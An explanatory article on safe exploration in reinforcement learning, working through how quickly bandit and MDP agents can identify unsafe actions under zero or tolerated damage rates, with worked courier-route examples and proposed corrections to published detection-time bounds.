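# Learning to be safe in finite time: how quickly an agent can learn to avoid unsafe states

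## What does it mean to learn safety in finite time?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unfamiliar environment while limiting the harm that the learning causes. It is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. Trial and error works well in games and simulators, where a crash does no harm, but errors on a road or in a power grid can hurt people or damage equipment. An agent that starts without knowing which actions cause harm will usually have to cause some to find out. How much harm it has to cause, and whether the harm ever stops, depends on the environment and the learning method.

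Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) argued in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that an agent can identify every unsafe action after a finite expected number of trials, provided its designers accept slightly less reward than it could otherwise earn. The paper covers only the simplest setting, the bandit, where an action has no consequences beyond the trial itself. In *Assured RL*, a report from December 2020, they extended the idea to settings where an action can have consequences many steps later.

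Hancheng Min of Johns Hopkins then joined them. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) treated both settings together and proved that the search for unsafe actions ends in finite expected time in each. They posted a first version in May 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* published the paper in 2023. By then Bazerque had moved to the University of Pittsburgh. He and Mallada led the research, according to *Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (2023), a news item from the university's Swanson School of Engineering.

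### Bandits and the damage signal

The multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine. In each trial, the agent pulls one of several machines, or "arms". Each arm pays out according to its own fixed probabilities, which the agent can learn about only by pulling it. Pulling an arm does not affect the probabilities of later payouts. A courier firm that picks one of three routes every morning faces roughly this problem, as long as today's choice does not affect tomorrow's traffic.

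Castellano and colleagues have the agent observe a damage signal $D_t$ as well as the payout after each trial. The signal is 1 if harm occurred (an unsafe event) and 0 otherwise. For the courier firm, $D_t = 1$ might mean that the parcel arrived broken. One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something breaks, but then a large enough profit can outweigh the breakage. Castellano and colleagues keep the signal separate because, they argue in *Assured RL*, soft penalties of this kind carry no hard guarantee.

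Each machine $a$ has a probability of damage $\mu_a$, and the designer sets a tolerated level μ. An action is unsafe if $\mu_a > \mu$. At μ = 0, every machine that can ever cause damage is unsafe. At μ = 0.1, a route that breaks one parcel in twenty is safe and a route that breaks one in five is not. So an unsafe action can go well on a given day, and when μ is above zero a safe action can go badly. (In the 2020 bandit paper μ stands for the required probability of a *safe* outcome, so a value of 0.9 there corresponds to 0.1 in the journal paper.)

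### When actions have consequences

A Markov decision process, or MDP, drops the assumption that trials don't affect later ones. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each next state from a given state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Castellano and colleagues use a small maze as their example. The states are the squares of a grid, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, ordinary moves earn nothing, and bumping into a wall counts as damage. The shortest path runs through a narrow corridor where two of the four moves hit a wall.

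A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The value function measures how well a policy does from a given state $s$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1} \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the goal on its fifth move has a value of 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, at the start. A policy that takes the longer route and arrives on the fifteenth move has a value of about 2.3.

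In the maze, damage is immediate, but in other settings it can come later than the action that made it possible. Pushing a sledge off the top of an icy slope breaks nothing, for example, but once the sledge is moving, no steering can keep it from hitting the wall at the bottom. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between satisfying every constraint now and continuing to satisfy them later. Because damage can be delayed, the journal paper classifies pairs of a state and an action. A pair is unsafe if, after it, no later behaviour can bring the probability of damage to zero. Castellano and colleagues use a table, the barrier function, to record whether each pair is unsafe. A state is unsafe if every action available in it is unsafe.

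### Exposure, detection time and regret

Three numbers describe how a learning run went, and they can come apart.

Exposure is the number of times the agent has taken an unsafe action, whether or not damage followed. If $A_\tau$ is the action in trial τ, the exposure after $t$ trials of a bandit is

$$E_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}(\mu_{A_\tau} > \mu),$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The 2020 bandit paper has the same quantity under the name "handicap". In an MDP the count runs over unsafe state-action pairs. Detection time is the number of trials until the agent has identified every unsafe action or pair. Regret, the standard yardstick in the study of bandits, is the total reward lost by comparison with always acting optimally.

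Suppose the courier firm tolerates no breakage (μ = 0). The north route earns 5 a day and the east route 2, and neither ever breaks a parcel. The south route earns 4 but breaks a parcel one day in three. The agent drops a route as soon as it causes damage. Ten days might go like this:

| Trial | Route | Damage signal | Exposure so far | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 0 | 0 | 3 |
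| 2 | South | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | North | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | South | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | East | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | North | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | South | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | East | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 | North | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | East | 0 | 3 | 15 |

One parcel broke. Exposure is 3, detection time is 7 and regret is 15. Exposure cannot rise after the seventh trial because the only unsafe route is gone, but regret keeps rising as long as the agent chooses east. Low exposure does not imply quick detection, since an agent that took the north route for the first fifty days would have zero exposure and a detection time above fifty.

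Detection time is also something only an outside observer can know. On day eight the agent cannot tell whether east is harmless or breaks one parcel in a thousand. It has in fact finished learning about safety, but it cannot confirm that from its data.

### No harm, finite harm, or harm that fades

"The agent learns safely" can mean different things. The strictest meaning is that no unsafe event ever happens, even in the first trial. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), the designer restricts the agent before learning begins to actions that provably keep the system inside its permitted region, so the agent only has to learn which of those actions yields the most reward. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also ensures safety at every time step. Such a guarantee requires some prior information, because otherwise the agent has no way to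 identify an unsafe action before first trying one. Castellano and colleagues start without such information and concede that unsafe events during training are then unavoidable.

When the designer tolerates no damage (μ = 0), the guarantee is a finite number of unsafe events and none afterwards. If the designer tolerates some damage, the guarantee applies to unsafe *actions* instead. The agent stops using routes that break too many parcels, but the routes it keeps may still break a few.

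The least demanding reading is safety in the limit, where the probability of an unsafe event shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. It can be mistaken for the finite promise, but it allows far more harm. An agent whose probability of an unsafe event in trial $t$ is $1/t$ is safe in the limit, yet its expected number of unsafe events is about 7.5 after a thousand trials and 14.4 after a million, and grows without bound. The agent is also safe in the limit if the probability is $1/t^2$, but then the expected total stays below 1.65.

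Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, write that methods which constrain average harm typically offer safety only in the limit, with a possibly unbounded number of violations along the way. The maze experiment in *Assured RL* illustrates the difference. Over 1,000 runs of each agent, collisions levelled off for the agent that deletes unsafe actions but continued for an ordinary learning agent. The ordinary agent kept hitting walls despite receiving a reward of minus infinity for doing so, because its exploration rule made it act at random some of the time (the setting was 0.1), and random moves can include moves into walls unless those actions have been deleted.

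### On average, almost always, or always

The guarantee that harm stays within a limit can also vary in strength. The limit holds in expectation if the average harm over many runs stays within it, with high probability if, say, 95 per cent of runs stay within it, and almost surely if the probability of exceeding it is zero.

A tiny example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* makes it easy to see how far apart these are. The agent has two moves. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. Let the limit be three units of damage per run. The best plan is to go left three times and then right, but carrying it out requires keeping count. Consider an agent that keeps no count and goes left with the same probability $p$ each time:

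- With $p$ = 3/4 it goes left three times per run on average, so it respects the limit in expectation. It also goes left at least four times with probability (3/4)⁴, and so breaks the limit in nearly a third of its runs.
- To respect the limit in 95 per cent of runs, $p$ can be at most about 0.47.
- To respect it almost surely, $p$ must be zero, and the agent gives up the reward entirely.

Castellano and colleagues conclude that an agent under an almost-sure limit needs a memory of the damage so far.

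How strictly a limit holds is separate from when it starts to hold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, requires its limit to hold in every episode from the start, but the limit applies to expected cost, so a single episode may exceed it. If the limit on expected damage is zero, however, damage almost surely never occurs, because it cannot be negative, as Castellano and colleagues point out in the journal paper.

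The paper's results guarantee that the agent identifies every unsafe action with probability one and that, in the zero-tolerance case, the remaining policies avoid damage with probability one. The guarantee on waiting time is weaker, since the wait is finite on average but can be much longer in an unlucky run.

### Why safety might be easier to learn than optimality

The central claim of the 2020 bandit paper is that sorting actions into safe and unsafe is easier than finding the best one, and that it is worth doing separately. At zero tolerance, a single broken parcel proves a route unsafe, no matter how many good days follow. No single observation can show which route pays best. If earnings vary from day to day and two routes average 5.0 and 4.9, a bad week can make the better one look worse, so the agent has to keep retrying whichever seems inferior. Its regret therefore grows without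 bound, though only logarithmically, whereas its exposure can stay below a constant.

The drawback is that the agent causes harm while it learns, and if μ is above zero it may also discard safe actions. With μ above zero, one broken parcel is weak evidence that a machine is unsafe, so the agent needs a statistical test that allows for some error. Castellano and colleagues give an example whose settings amount to a tolerated damage rate of 10 per cent, a slack ε of 2 points and an error tolerance α of 5 per cent. The agent then keeps a machine with a damage rate of 8 per cent or less with probability at least 95 per cent. A machine at 9 per cent is also safe by definition, but this guarantee does not cover it, so the agent might discard it even if it offers the highest reward.

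Whether learning safety is "easier" depends on what it is compared with. The contrast between finite and unbounded holds against an agent that keeps losing reward as it searches for the exact best action. An agent that will settle for a nearly optimal policy can also finish after finitely many samples, and Castellano and colleagues make this comparison in the journal paper. In their analysis, detecting unsafe pairs still takes fewer samples because it does not require accurate estimates of long-run reward. The safety test also needs a margin, called the slack, unless no damage is tolerated.

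## How long does it take to discard actions when no harm is tolerated?

When the designer tolerates no damage (μ = 0), the agent can follow the rule from the earlier courier example and drop an action the first time it causes damage. Castellano and colleagues call this rule the "Flawless Inspector" in the journal paper. The agent starts with a list of all $K$ actions and never restores one it has dropped.

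The agent never deletes a safe action, because at zero tolerance a safe action is one that cannot cause damage. This relies on an accurate damage signal. If a faulty sensor reported damage in one trial out of a thousand, the agent would drop a harmless action after about a thousand tries on average, and would eventually drop them all.

An unsafe action with damage probability $\mu_a$ lasts for $1/\mu_a$ tries on average. To see why, call the average $m$. The agent tries the action once. With probability $\mu_a$ it sees damage and is done. Otherwise it is back where it started, with $m$ more tries to expect:

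$$m = 1 + (1-\mu_a)\,m, \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

If $M$ of the actions are unsafe, numbered 1 to $M$, adding up their averages gives a ceiling on expected exposure after any number of trials:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_t] \le \sum_{a=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

It is an upper bound because at time $t$ the agent may not yet have identified every unsafe action and may have barely tried some of them. The bound holds however the agent chooses among the actions it has not discarded.

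There can never be more than $M$ damage events, whatever the damage probabilities are, because each one removes an unsafe action. When damage is rarer, the agent tries an unsafe action more times before discarding it, but the limit on damage events stays the same. For example, a route that breaks a parcel one day in a thousand will be tried a thousand times on average before the agent drops it, but it will break only one parcel.

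### How long the search lasts

Detection time depends on how often the agent gets round to the unsafe actions. Suppose it chooses uniformly at random from its list, and every unsafe action has the same damage probability $\mu_{\text{low}}$. At the start, a trial causes damage with probability $M\mu_{\text{low}}/K$, so the average wait for the first damage is $K/(M\mu_{\text{low}})$. The list then has $K-1$ actions, $M-1$ of them unsafe, and the next wait averages $(K-1)/((M-1)\mu_{\text{low}})$. Adding all the waits gives

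$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\frac{K-i}{M-i}.$$

If some of the unsafe actions cause damage more often than $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the waits get shorter and the sum becomes an upper bound.

Take a courier firm with ten routes, three of which each break a parcel one day in ten:

| Routes left | Unsafe routes left | Chance of damage per day | Average wait (days) | Of which on unsafe routes |
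|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3% | 33.3 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.2% | 45 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.25% | 80 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **158.3** | **30** |

So the search takes about 158 days on average, 30 of them on unsafe routes, and the agent breaks exactly three parcels. Finding the last unsafe route takes half of the time, because by then the agent picks it only one day in eight. Search times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 97 days, and one run in twenty takes longer than about 344 days.

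A real firm wants to earn money while it learns, so it would not choose its routes uniformly at random. Castellano and colleagues therefore prove their result for a wider class of strategies, called λ-soft, in which the agent picks each of the $n$ remaining candidates with probability at least $\lambda/n$. Uniform choice has λ = 1. If the firm takes its favourite route nine days in ten and draws one at random on the tenth, λ is 0.1.

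The bound on expected detection time then grows by a factor of 1/λ, from 158 days to 1,583, and the search takes that long on average if the favourite is always a safe route. But expected exposure is still 30, and the firm still breaks three parcels, with more time between them.

In the journal paper's definition, the choice can depend only on which actions remain. But the proof relies only on the minimum probability, so it also covers an agent whose preferred route changes as it learns the reward for each one.

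### A mistake in the published formula

The journal paper replaces the sum with a tidier expression:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{1}{\lambda\mu_{\text{low}}}\bigl(M + (K-M)\log(M+1)\bigr).$$

For the ten routes, the formula gives 127 days, but the true mean is 158, so the formula cannot be an upper bound. The simplest example is a single unsafe route among the ten. The firm picks that route one day in ten and needs ten tries on average to detect that it is unsafe, so the mean is 100 days, but the formula gives 72.

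The error is in the last step of the proof. Each term of the sum equals $1 + (K-M)/(M-i)$, so the sum is exactly $M + (K-M)H_M$, where $H_M = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$ is the harmonic number. The proof then uses the inequality $H_M < \log(M+1)$, but $H_M$ is larger than $\log(M+1)$. For $M = 3$, $H_M$ is 1.83 and $\log(M+1)$ is 1.39. A valid upper bound on $H_M$ is $1 + \log M$, which gives about 177 days here.

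This correction comes from reworking the sum, not from a published erratum. It does not affect the main claim, because the expected detection time is finite either way. The printed expression is at most 31 per cent below the exact sum.

The paper also gives a limit that covers most unlucky runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the search ends within $1 + \log(1/\delta)$ times the bound on the mean. This result has the same mistake, because it uses that bound. At 95 per cent, the exact mean gives a limit of 633 days and the printed formula gives 508. Both are well above the actual figure of 344, so the printed limit still holds in this example.

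### Why regret keeps growing

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that an agent cannot avoid logarithmic growth in regret if it knows nothing about the payouts in advance. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a short proof of a similar result using only two actions.

The first action always pays exactly 0. The second pays a noisy amount that averages either Δ or −Δ, and the agent doesn't know which. It can find out only by trying the second action, and if the average is −Δ, each try costs it Δ. If it gives up after $x$ tries, though, there is still a chance of roughly $e^{-2\Delta^2 x}$ that it has abandoned the better action, in which case it loses Δ on every remaining trial. The potential loss grows with the number of trials $n$, so $x$ has to grow like $\log n$ to keep it in check. In at least one of the two cases, the regret is therefore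 no less than

$$\frac{\log(n\Delta^2/2)}{4\Delta}.$$

This floor grows slowly but never stops growing. With Δ = 0.5, it is 3.6 after ten thousand trials and 5.9 after a million.

This argument doesn't apply to exposure. An agent that wrongly gives up on a good action gets no more evidence about it, so the mistake can last forever. But wrongly keeping an unsafe action does no harm unless the agent tries it again, and each try has a chance $\mu_a$ of leading the agent to discard it, so the agent never needs to become convinced that any action is safe.

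### Bounded regret with a known threshold

The contrast is less striking because the two learners also start with different information. The safety learner knows from the start that an acceptable action must cause no damage at all, whereas the reward learner in Lai and Robbins's result doesn't know how much reward the best action gives. If the designer supplies that kind of information, the reward learner's regret can stay bounded too.

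Bubeck and colleagues consider an agent that knows the mean payout of the best action and the gap Δ to the next best. With two actions, the agent sets a threshold halfway between their means. It plays the action with the higher average payout so far if that average is above the threshold, and otherwise tries both. Its total regret is at most $\Delta + 16/\Delta$, or 32.5 for Δ = 0.5, however long it runs. The regret stays bounded because the probability that an average of $t$ payouts falls on the wrong side of the threshold is at most $e^{-t\Delta^2/8}$, and the sum of these probabilities over all $t$ is finite.

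The idea is much older than the work on safety. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Lai and Robbins obtained bounded regret in 1984 for an agent that knows a value separating the best mean from the others. They used sequential tests from the same family as those Castellano and colleagues apply when the designer tolerates some damage.

Knowing only the gap is not enough, because the two-action proof above works even if the agent knows Δ. An agent that knows only the best mean can achieve constant regret on any given problem, according to *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023), which cites 2019 work by Garivier and others. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that the constant cannot always be as small as a multiple of $1/\Delta$. For any number of trials $n$, there is some gap at which the regret is at least $\log(n/139)/(2\Delta)$.

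In many applications the designer knows neither number but could say what would be good enough. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best. Michel and colleagues apply the idea to bandits by setting a threshold $S$ and counting only how far an action's mean falls below it. Their simplest algorithm plays the action with the best average so far if that average is at least $S$, and otherwise picks at random. If the best action's mean exceeds the threshold, the total shortfall stays below a constant. For a threshold of 0.5, a best action that averages 0.7 and inadequate ones that average 0.3, their bound is about 20 per inadequate action.

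Earlier work was less clear about whether this was possible. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) found that regret could stay bounded if the agent accepts a fixed probability of misjudging an action, whereas regret grows logarithmically if the agent insists on the maximum. In 2017, Reverdy and others claimed a logarithmic lower bound for satisficing. Michel and colleagues trace that claim to a theorem about finding *all* the actions above the threshold, although the agent needs only one.

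Suppose the courier firm picks a route at random and sticks with it until a parcel breaks, then moves on to another. In the ten-route example, it would take an unsafe route only 3.75 times on average, compared with 30 for the full search, and in seven runs out of ten it would never break a parcel. Most of the exposure in the full search therefore comes from identifying every unsafe route. Having done that, the firm can look for the best-paying route among those that remain. If it stops at the first harmless route instead, it might be stuck with one that hardly pays.

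### Larger action sets, changing environments and budgets

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) extends constant satisficing regret to problems with infinitely many actions, such as choosing a price. Earlier bounds grew without limit as the best inadequate action approached the threshold, and on a continuous scale, inadequate prices can have mean rewards arbitrarily close to it. The paper's method, SELECT, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while, draws one of the actions it chose, and tests that action repeatedly. If a cautious lower estimate of the action's mean reward falls below the threshold, SELECT starts another round. Its bound depends on how far the *best* action exceeds the threshold, so inadequate actions just below the threshold no longer increase the bound.

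An algorithm with a constant average loss can still do very badly in some runs. Feng and colleagues show that SELECT's losses can be heavy-tailed, meaning very large losses are not rare enough, and they give a modified version that fixes this but has a somewhat larger average loss. The first-damage rule doesn't have this problem, because the chance that an unsafe action has not been discarded after $n$ tries is $(1-\mu_a)^n$. For a damage probability of 0.1, that is about one in 38,000 after a hundred tries.

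All these results assume that the environment stays the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time generally makes constant satisficing regret impossible. With $L$ stable periods over $T$ trials, the best achievable regret grows like $L\log T$ once $L$ is at least 2. Roughly, a run of poor payouts might come from a real change or from bad luck, and an agent that has to avoid false alarms over a longer horizon needs more evidence before it reacts.

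At zero tolerance, a safe route never breaks a parcel, so the firm cannot mistake bad luck for a change for the worse. If a safe route becomes unsafe, the firm drops it at the first breakage, so over any period it breaks at most $K$ parcels, one per route. The list of remaining routes becomes less useful, though, because the firm never retries a route that has been repaired, and it could end up with no routes if every one has a bad spell. The firm also can never be sure its search is over, since a route that is harmless today may not be next year.

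Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, add limited resources, such as stock or computing time, which each action uses up at an unknown rate. They still obtain constant satisficing regret when some mixture of actions meets the threshold within the budget. They also point out that an agent can earn a nearly optimal total reward yet repeatedly fall short of the threshold, because good trials offset bad ones in the total. This is similar to the reason for keeping damage separate from reward. However, their budget grows in proportion to the number of trials, so it limits the average rate of consumption. A cap on the total number of accidents would be much stricter.

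Bounded exposure is therefore not unique to safety, and the contrast with Lai and Robbins depends largely on what each agent knows at the outset. Zero tolerance differs in that a single instance of damage proves an action unsafe. A bandit algorithm judges actions by noisy payouts, so it can always be wrong. Michel and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both warn against testing for a while and then committing to the apparent winner, because even a small chance of error makes the expected loss grow in proportion to time. The first-damage rule can delete actions permanently because it never deletes a safe one. It also needs fewer tries when the differences are small. Halving the damage probability doubles the number of tries needed to catch an unsafe action, whereas halving the gap between a poor payout and the threshold can quadruple the number needed to rule that payout out.

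### What the designer cannot promise in advance

The bounds on exposure and detection time both depend on the damage probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in the 2020 paper. A designer can therefore promise that the expected search time is finite but cannot say how long it will be. Harm might be rare enough that the agent fails to detect it by any deadline the designer sets. A route that breaks one parcel in ten thousand has a 90 per cent chance of going a thousand days without a breakage.

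A known lower limit on the damage probability of unsafe actions changes this. If the firm knows that every unsafe route has at least a one-in-ten chance of breaking a parcel each day, it can stop testing each of the ten routes after 51 days without damage. The whole test takes at most 510 days, and the chance of leaving any unsafe route on the list is below 5 per cent. If the limit is one in a thousand, the same assurance takes about 5,300 days per route, more than fourteen years.

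The firm may have no such limit. It will still break at most one parcel per route, because that cap doesn't depend on the probabilities. To get an explicit bound on exposure as well, Castellano and colleagues stop requiring that actions never cause damage and let the designer tolerate a small rate of it.

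## How long does it take when a small rate of harm is tolerated?

If the courier firm accepts that a good route may break one parcel in ten, the agent has to work out whether a route breaks parcels too often, with one new result per trip. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test for this, with a separate copy for each action. An ordinary statistical test uses a sample of fixed size, whereas a sequential test is updated after every observation and stops as soon as there is enough evidence. Wald (1945) introduced the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and manufacturers used it for quality control.

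### How the test works

The test compares two hypotheses about an action's damage probability $\mu_a$:

$$H_0:\ \mu_a \le \mu - \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ \mu_a > \mu.$$

Under $H_0$ the action is safe by at least the slack ε, and under $H_1$ it is unsafe. After each trial, the agent calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at a damage rate of μ than at a rate of $\mu-\varepsilon$. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio, after $t$ trials of the action and $k$ damage events, is

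$$\Lambda_t = k\,\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon} \;-\; (t-k)\,\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}.$$

Every damage event raises Λ by a fixed amount, and every trial without damage lowers it by a fixed amount. The agent discards the action once Λ reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, which means the results are at least $1/\alpha$ times as likely at the higher damage rate as at the lower one.

Suppose the firm tolerates a damage rate of 10 per cent and sets the slack at 5 points and the error tolerance α at 0.1. Each breakage then doubles the likelihood ratio, and each trip without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The firm drops the route when the ratio reaches 10. Solving for the number of breakages gives the rule

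$$k \ge 3.08 + 0.072\,t.$$

Three breakages in a row raise the ratio only to 8, so the firm never drops a route before the fourth breakage. It drops the route at the fourth breakage if that comes by the 12th trip, at the fifth if it comes by the 26th, and at the sixth if it comes by the 40th. For example, if a route breaks parcels on its second, fifth, ninth and eleventh trips, the ratio after the eleventh is 16 × 0.947⁷, or about 11, and the firm drops the route.

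Wald's original test also has a lower threshold, at which the tester accepts $H_0$ and stops. Castellano and colleagues remove this threshold, so the agent either discards an action or keeps testing it. With a lower threshold, a few unsafe actions would pass by luck, and the agent might then use them forever. Removing the threshold has little downside, because the agent tests a safe action by using it.

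### What the test catches and what it loses

The speed of the test depends on the drift, which is the average change in Λ per trial:

$$R_a = \mu_a\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon} + (1-\mu_a)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}.$$

When $\mu_a$ equals μ, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two damage rates. In general, the divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation, in favour of $Q$, when $Q$ is true. For yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

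$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The larger it is, the fewer observations are needed to tell them apart. It is not symmetric. For example, kl(0.1, 0.05) is 0.0207 and kl(0.05, 0.1) is 0.0167.

The drift rises with the damage rate, so for every unsafe action it is at least $\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)$, which is positive. By the law of large numbers, $\Lambda_t/t$ converges to the drift with probability one, so $\Lambda_t$ grows without limit and eventually crosses the threshold. The agent therefore detects every unsafe action almost surely, as long as it keeps trying all the actions on its list.

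The proof that the agent rarely discards a safe action starts with an action whose damage rate is exactly $\mu-\varepsilon$. When a sequence of results leads the agent to discard this action, the likelihood ratio is at least $1/\alpha$, so the sequence is at most $\alpha$ times as probable at the rate $\mu-\varepsilon$ as at the rate $\mu$. At most one such sequence can occur in a run, so the probability of discarding the action is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. This sum is at most 1 at the rate $\mu$, so it is at most $\alpha$ at the rate $\mu-\varepsilon$.

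The agent is no more likely to discard an action with a lower damage rate than one with a higher rate. To compare two such actions, we can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and count an action as causing damage if the number is below its damage rate. The action with the lower rate then causes damage only in trials where the other does too, so its Λ is never higher, and the agent cannot discard it without also discarding the other. Castellano and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the probabilities of each sequence.

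They describe the test as inconclusive between $\mu-\varepsilon$ and μ. In much of that range, though, the outcome is certain. In the example, the drift is zero at a damage rate of about 7.2 per cent and positive above it, so the law of large numbers applies to these actions as well:

| Damage rate of the route | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2% | The firm drops it in fewer than one run in 1,000 |
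| 5% | The firm drops it in 5 to 10% of runs |
| 6% | The firm drops it in 21 to 30% of runs |
| 7% | The firm drops it in 75 to 80% of runs |
| 7.2 to 10% | The firm always drops it, although it is within tolerance |
| Above 10% | The firm always drops it |

(Some entries are ranges because the last breakage can leave the likelihood ratio at any value from 10 to just under 20.) So the firm does not start rejecting routes for certain at the tolerated level of 10 per cent. A designer who wants to keep an action at 9 per cent has to choose a smaller slack, which makes the test take longer.

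### An error in the published detection time

According to the journal paper, the agent discards an unsafe action after an average of at most

$$1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}$$

tries, or 112 in the example. The formula is slightly too small, because of a mistake that also appears in the 2020 paper.

The proof starts from Wald's identity, by which the average of a sum with a random number of terms equals the average number of terms times the average term. If $T$ is the number of tries until the agent discards the action, the average final value of Λ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[T]\,R_a$. Before the last try, Λ was still below $\log(1/\alpha)$. To bound its average final value, the proof adds $R_a$ to this threshold for the last try, as if that try were a fresh draw with the usual chance of damage.

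But a trial without damage lowers Λ, so the test can stop only on a trial with damage, which adds $\log(\mu/(\mu-\varepsilon))$ to Λ. In the example, this increase is 0.69, compared with a drift of 0.02.

The error is easiest to see when a single damage event is enough for the agent to discard an action. With μ = 0.1, $\mu-\varepsilon$ = 0.0001 and α = 0.5, the formula gives 2.2 tries. But an action with a damage rate of 10 per cent takes ten tries on average to cause any damage, and the agent cannot discard it before then. As ε increases further towards μ, the test becomes the first-damage rule, which needs $1/\mu$ tries on average for such an action, but the value given by the published formula falls towards one try.

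Using the correct size for the last step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log\dfrac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

To prove this, we first stop the test after at most $n$ tries. The final value of Λ is at most the numerator, because Λ was below $\log(1/\alpha)$ before the last try and one try adds at most $\log(\mu/(\mu-\varepsilon))$. By Wald's identity, the average number of tries times the drift is therefore at most the numerator. This bound holds for every $n$, so it also holds without the cut-off.

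The repaired bound is 145 tries in the main example and 12.8 in the counterexample. As ε approaches μ, the bound tends to $1/\mu$, as it should. For an action whose rate of harm is well above the tolerated level, replacing the divergence in the denominator with the action's own drift gives a tighter bound. For a route that breaks one parcel in five, the bound is about 31 trips.

This correction, like the one to the zero-tolerance formula, comes from reworking the proof. The expected detection time is still finite, and the designer can still calculate an upper bound on it in advance.

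The published figure is very close to the best any test could achieve. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower bound on the average number of observations for every test that catches unsafe actions with probability one and wrongly rejects with probability at most α. The bound is $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the divergence, which is 111.5 here. The published formula adds only one observation to this. In this example, the last breakage takes Λ about 0.25 past the threshold on average, so the actual mean for a route at 10 per cent is near 124.

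The mistake carries over to the results for the whole list of actions. With $M$ unsafe actions, expected exposure is at most $M$ times the bound for one action. Castellano and colleagues then multiply the exposure bound by $(K-M+1)/\lambda$ to bound the total detection time. This step is sound because each trial has at least a $\lambda/(K-M+1)$ chance of picking an unsafe action until the search is over.

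Three of the ten routes from before are unsafe, with damage rates of about 10 per cent. Under the repaired bound, the firm uses unsafe routes on at most 435 days on average. If it chooses uniformly at random, it finds all three within an average of 3,481 days, or about nine and a half years. This second figure is an overestimate, because it assumes throughout that only one unsafe route is left to find. Even so, tolerating some damage leads to much slower learning and more broken parcels. At zero tolerance, the firm spent 30 days on the three unsafe routes and broke three parcels, whereas it may now break more than forty before it has enough evidence that those routes are too risky.

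### Faster detection or fewer lost actions

A designer can shorten the test by increasing either ε or α, but both changes sacrifice safe actions. The next table uses the repaired bound for a route that breaks one parcel in ten, with 10 per cent tolerated:

| Slack ε | Error limit α applies up to | Certain discard above | Mean trips at most, α = 0.1 | Mean trips at most, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
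| 1 point | 9% | 9.5% | 4,073 | 7,968 |
| 2 points | 8% | 9.0% | 997 | 1,906 |
| 5 points | 5% | 7.2% | 145 | 257 |
| 8 points | 2% | 5.0% | 46 | 74 |

The number of trips depends much more on the slack than on α. Halving the slack from 2 points to 1 roughly quadruples the number of trips, because the divergence between two nearby rates shrinks with the square of the gap between them. Making α ten times smaller less than doubles the number, which depends on α only through its logarithm.

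This means that protecting a whole list of safe actions takes relatively few extra trips. The error tolerance applies to each action separately, so with seven safe routes and α = 0.1, the firm has up to a 52 per cent chance of losing at least one. To keep all seven with 90 per cent probability, it can divide α by seven, which raises the bound from 145 trips to 239.

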